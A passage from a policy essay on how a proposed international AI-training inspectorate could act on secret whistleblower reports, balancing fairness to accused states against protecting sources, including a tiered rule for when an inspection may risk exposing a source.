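A state can fairly object that secret accusations are easy to invent and hard to rebut. It cannot show that a source was mistaken about the date or bore a grudge without knowing what she wrote. A rival government might also send the inspectorate false reports to gain access to a competitor's laboratory.

The inspectorate can partly answer this objection by using reports only as leads and basing its findings on evidence its inspectors collect themselves. An inspection does less harm than a penalty, so it needs less evidence. If inspectors found nothing, the inspectorate would have to close the case or keep looking, even if staff strongly believed the source.

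This rule would not have solved the problem in the Lubanga case, where the withheld documents might have helped the accused. The inspectorate could face the same problem if one engineer reports an undeclared training job and another writes that it was a test that crashed after ten minutes. Before making any finding, the inspectorate should search its own files for information that might help the accused state. It should give the state the substance of that information, for example that the job may have stopped almost immediately, without saying that a person supplied it.

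Independent reviewers could check whether the inspectorate had done this. They should be able to read everything except the identity files, and they should open an identity file only if it might contain something that would clear the state. The inspectorate should refuse information from governments that bar reviewers from seeing it, because a similar condition stalled the Lubanga case.

The state could also choose an advocate from an approved list to challenge the secret material on its behalf. Britain uses security-cleared lawyers called special advocates in some court cases. They normally cannot discuss the secret evidence with the person they represent, which protects the source but makes it harder to discover an innocent explanation. A state's advocate would be an obvious target for that state's intelligence service, so advocates should read the material only in the inspectorate's building.

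The state should receive a redacted summary of the evidence. If even a summary would identify the source, the inspectorate should drop that evidence rather than ask the state to accept it on trust.

### When to risk the source

Sometimes no method that protects the source will work in time. For example, a laboratory might be about to finish a prohibited training run that only five people know about and that does not show up in the meter readings. The inspectorate needs a rule for such cases before it opens the channel, because officials under pressure may underestimate the danger to someone they have never met.

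No existing body offers a tested rule, so the limits proposed below are based on the 5% and 20% limits suggested earlier for sources deciding whether to report. Before each visit, the triage unit's reviewer would estimate how strongly the state would suspect any one person afterwards.

| Situation | Highest acceptable suspicion of one person | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The violation is over, or its evidence will last | 5% | Head of the triage unit |
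| The violation continues, and evidence may disappear before a safer visit | 20%, if the source accepted this risk | Majority of the outside panel |
| Many people could die, and no safer method would work in time | No fixed limit | Four of the panel's five members |

The submission page should ask each source how much risk she accepts. An answer in her first message is more trustworthy than a later one, because the police could have taken over her mailbox in the meantime. If she does not answer, the inspectorate should assume she accepts only the lowest level of risk.

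Before using the last row, the panel should have good reason to believe the report, apart from how serious the claim is. Otherwise a state could invent a serious threat to learn how the inspectorate responds. The panel should also check that the visit has a realistic chance of stopping the danger. If the laboratory could finish the run or copy the model elsewhere during the 24 hours before access, the visit might expose the source without preventing anything.

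If the panel approves the visit, staff should first leave a warning in the source's mailbox and start any plan to get her out of the country. They may have to act before she reads the warning. Inspectors should still search widely and ask standard questions, since even an urgent visit need not point to one person.

The Executive Council should not make this decision, because the accused government may sit on it. Under the MIRI draft, the council would still have to approve the inspection, and the technical body would have to pass all its information to Washington and Beijing. Both provisions would need to change before the panel could protect anyone who reported on either country. One option is for the panel to certify that the grounds are sufficient, and for the inspection to go ahead unless a large majority of the council objects, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

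The last row, which allows the inspectorate to expose a source without her consent, is defensible only when many people could otherwise die. A strict ban would oblige officials to let them die to protect one person, and the source may have reported precisely to prevent those deaths. Some people will still think it wrong ever to expose her without consent, because she trusted the inspectorate and may be the only person harmed by its decision. Other employees may also stop reporting if they see her arrested. Losing half of the 100 serious reports the inspectorate might receive each year could do more harm than one successful inspection does good. The inspectorate should publish the rule on the submission page so that a source can decide whether to write at all.
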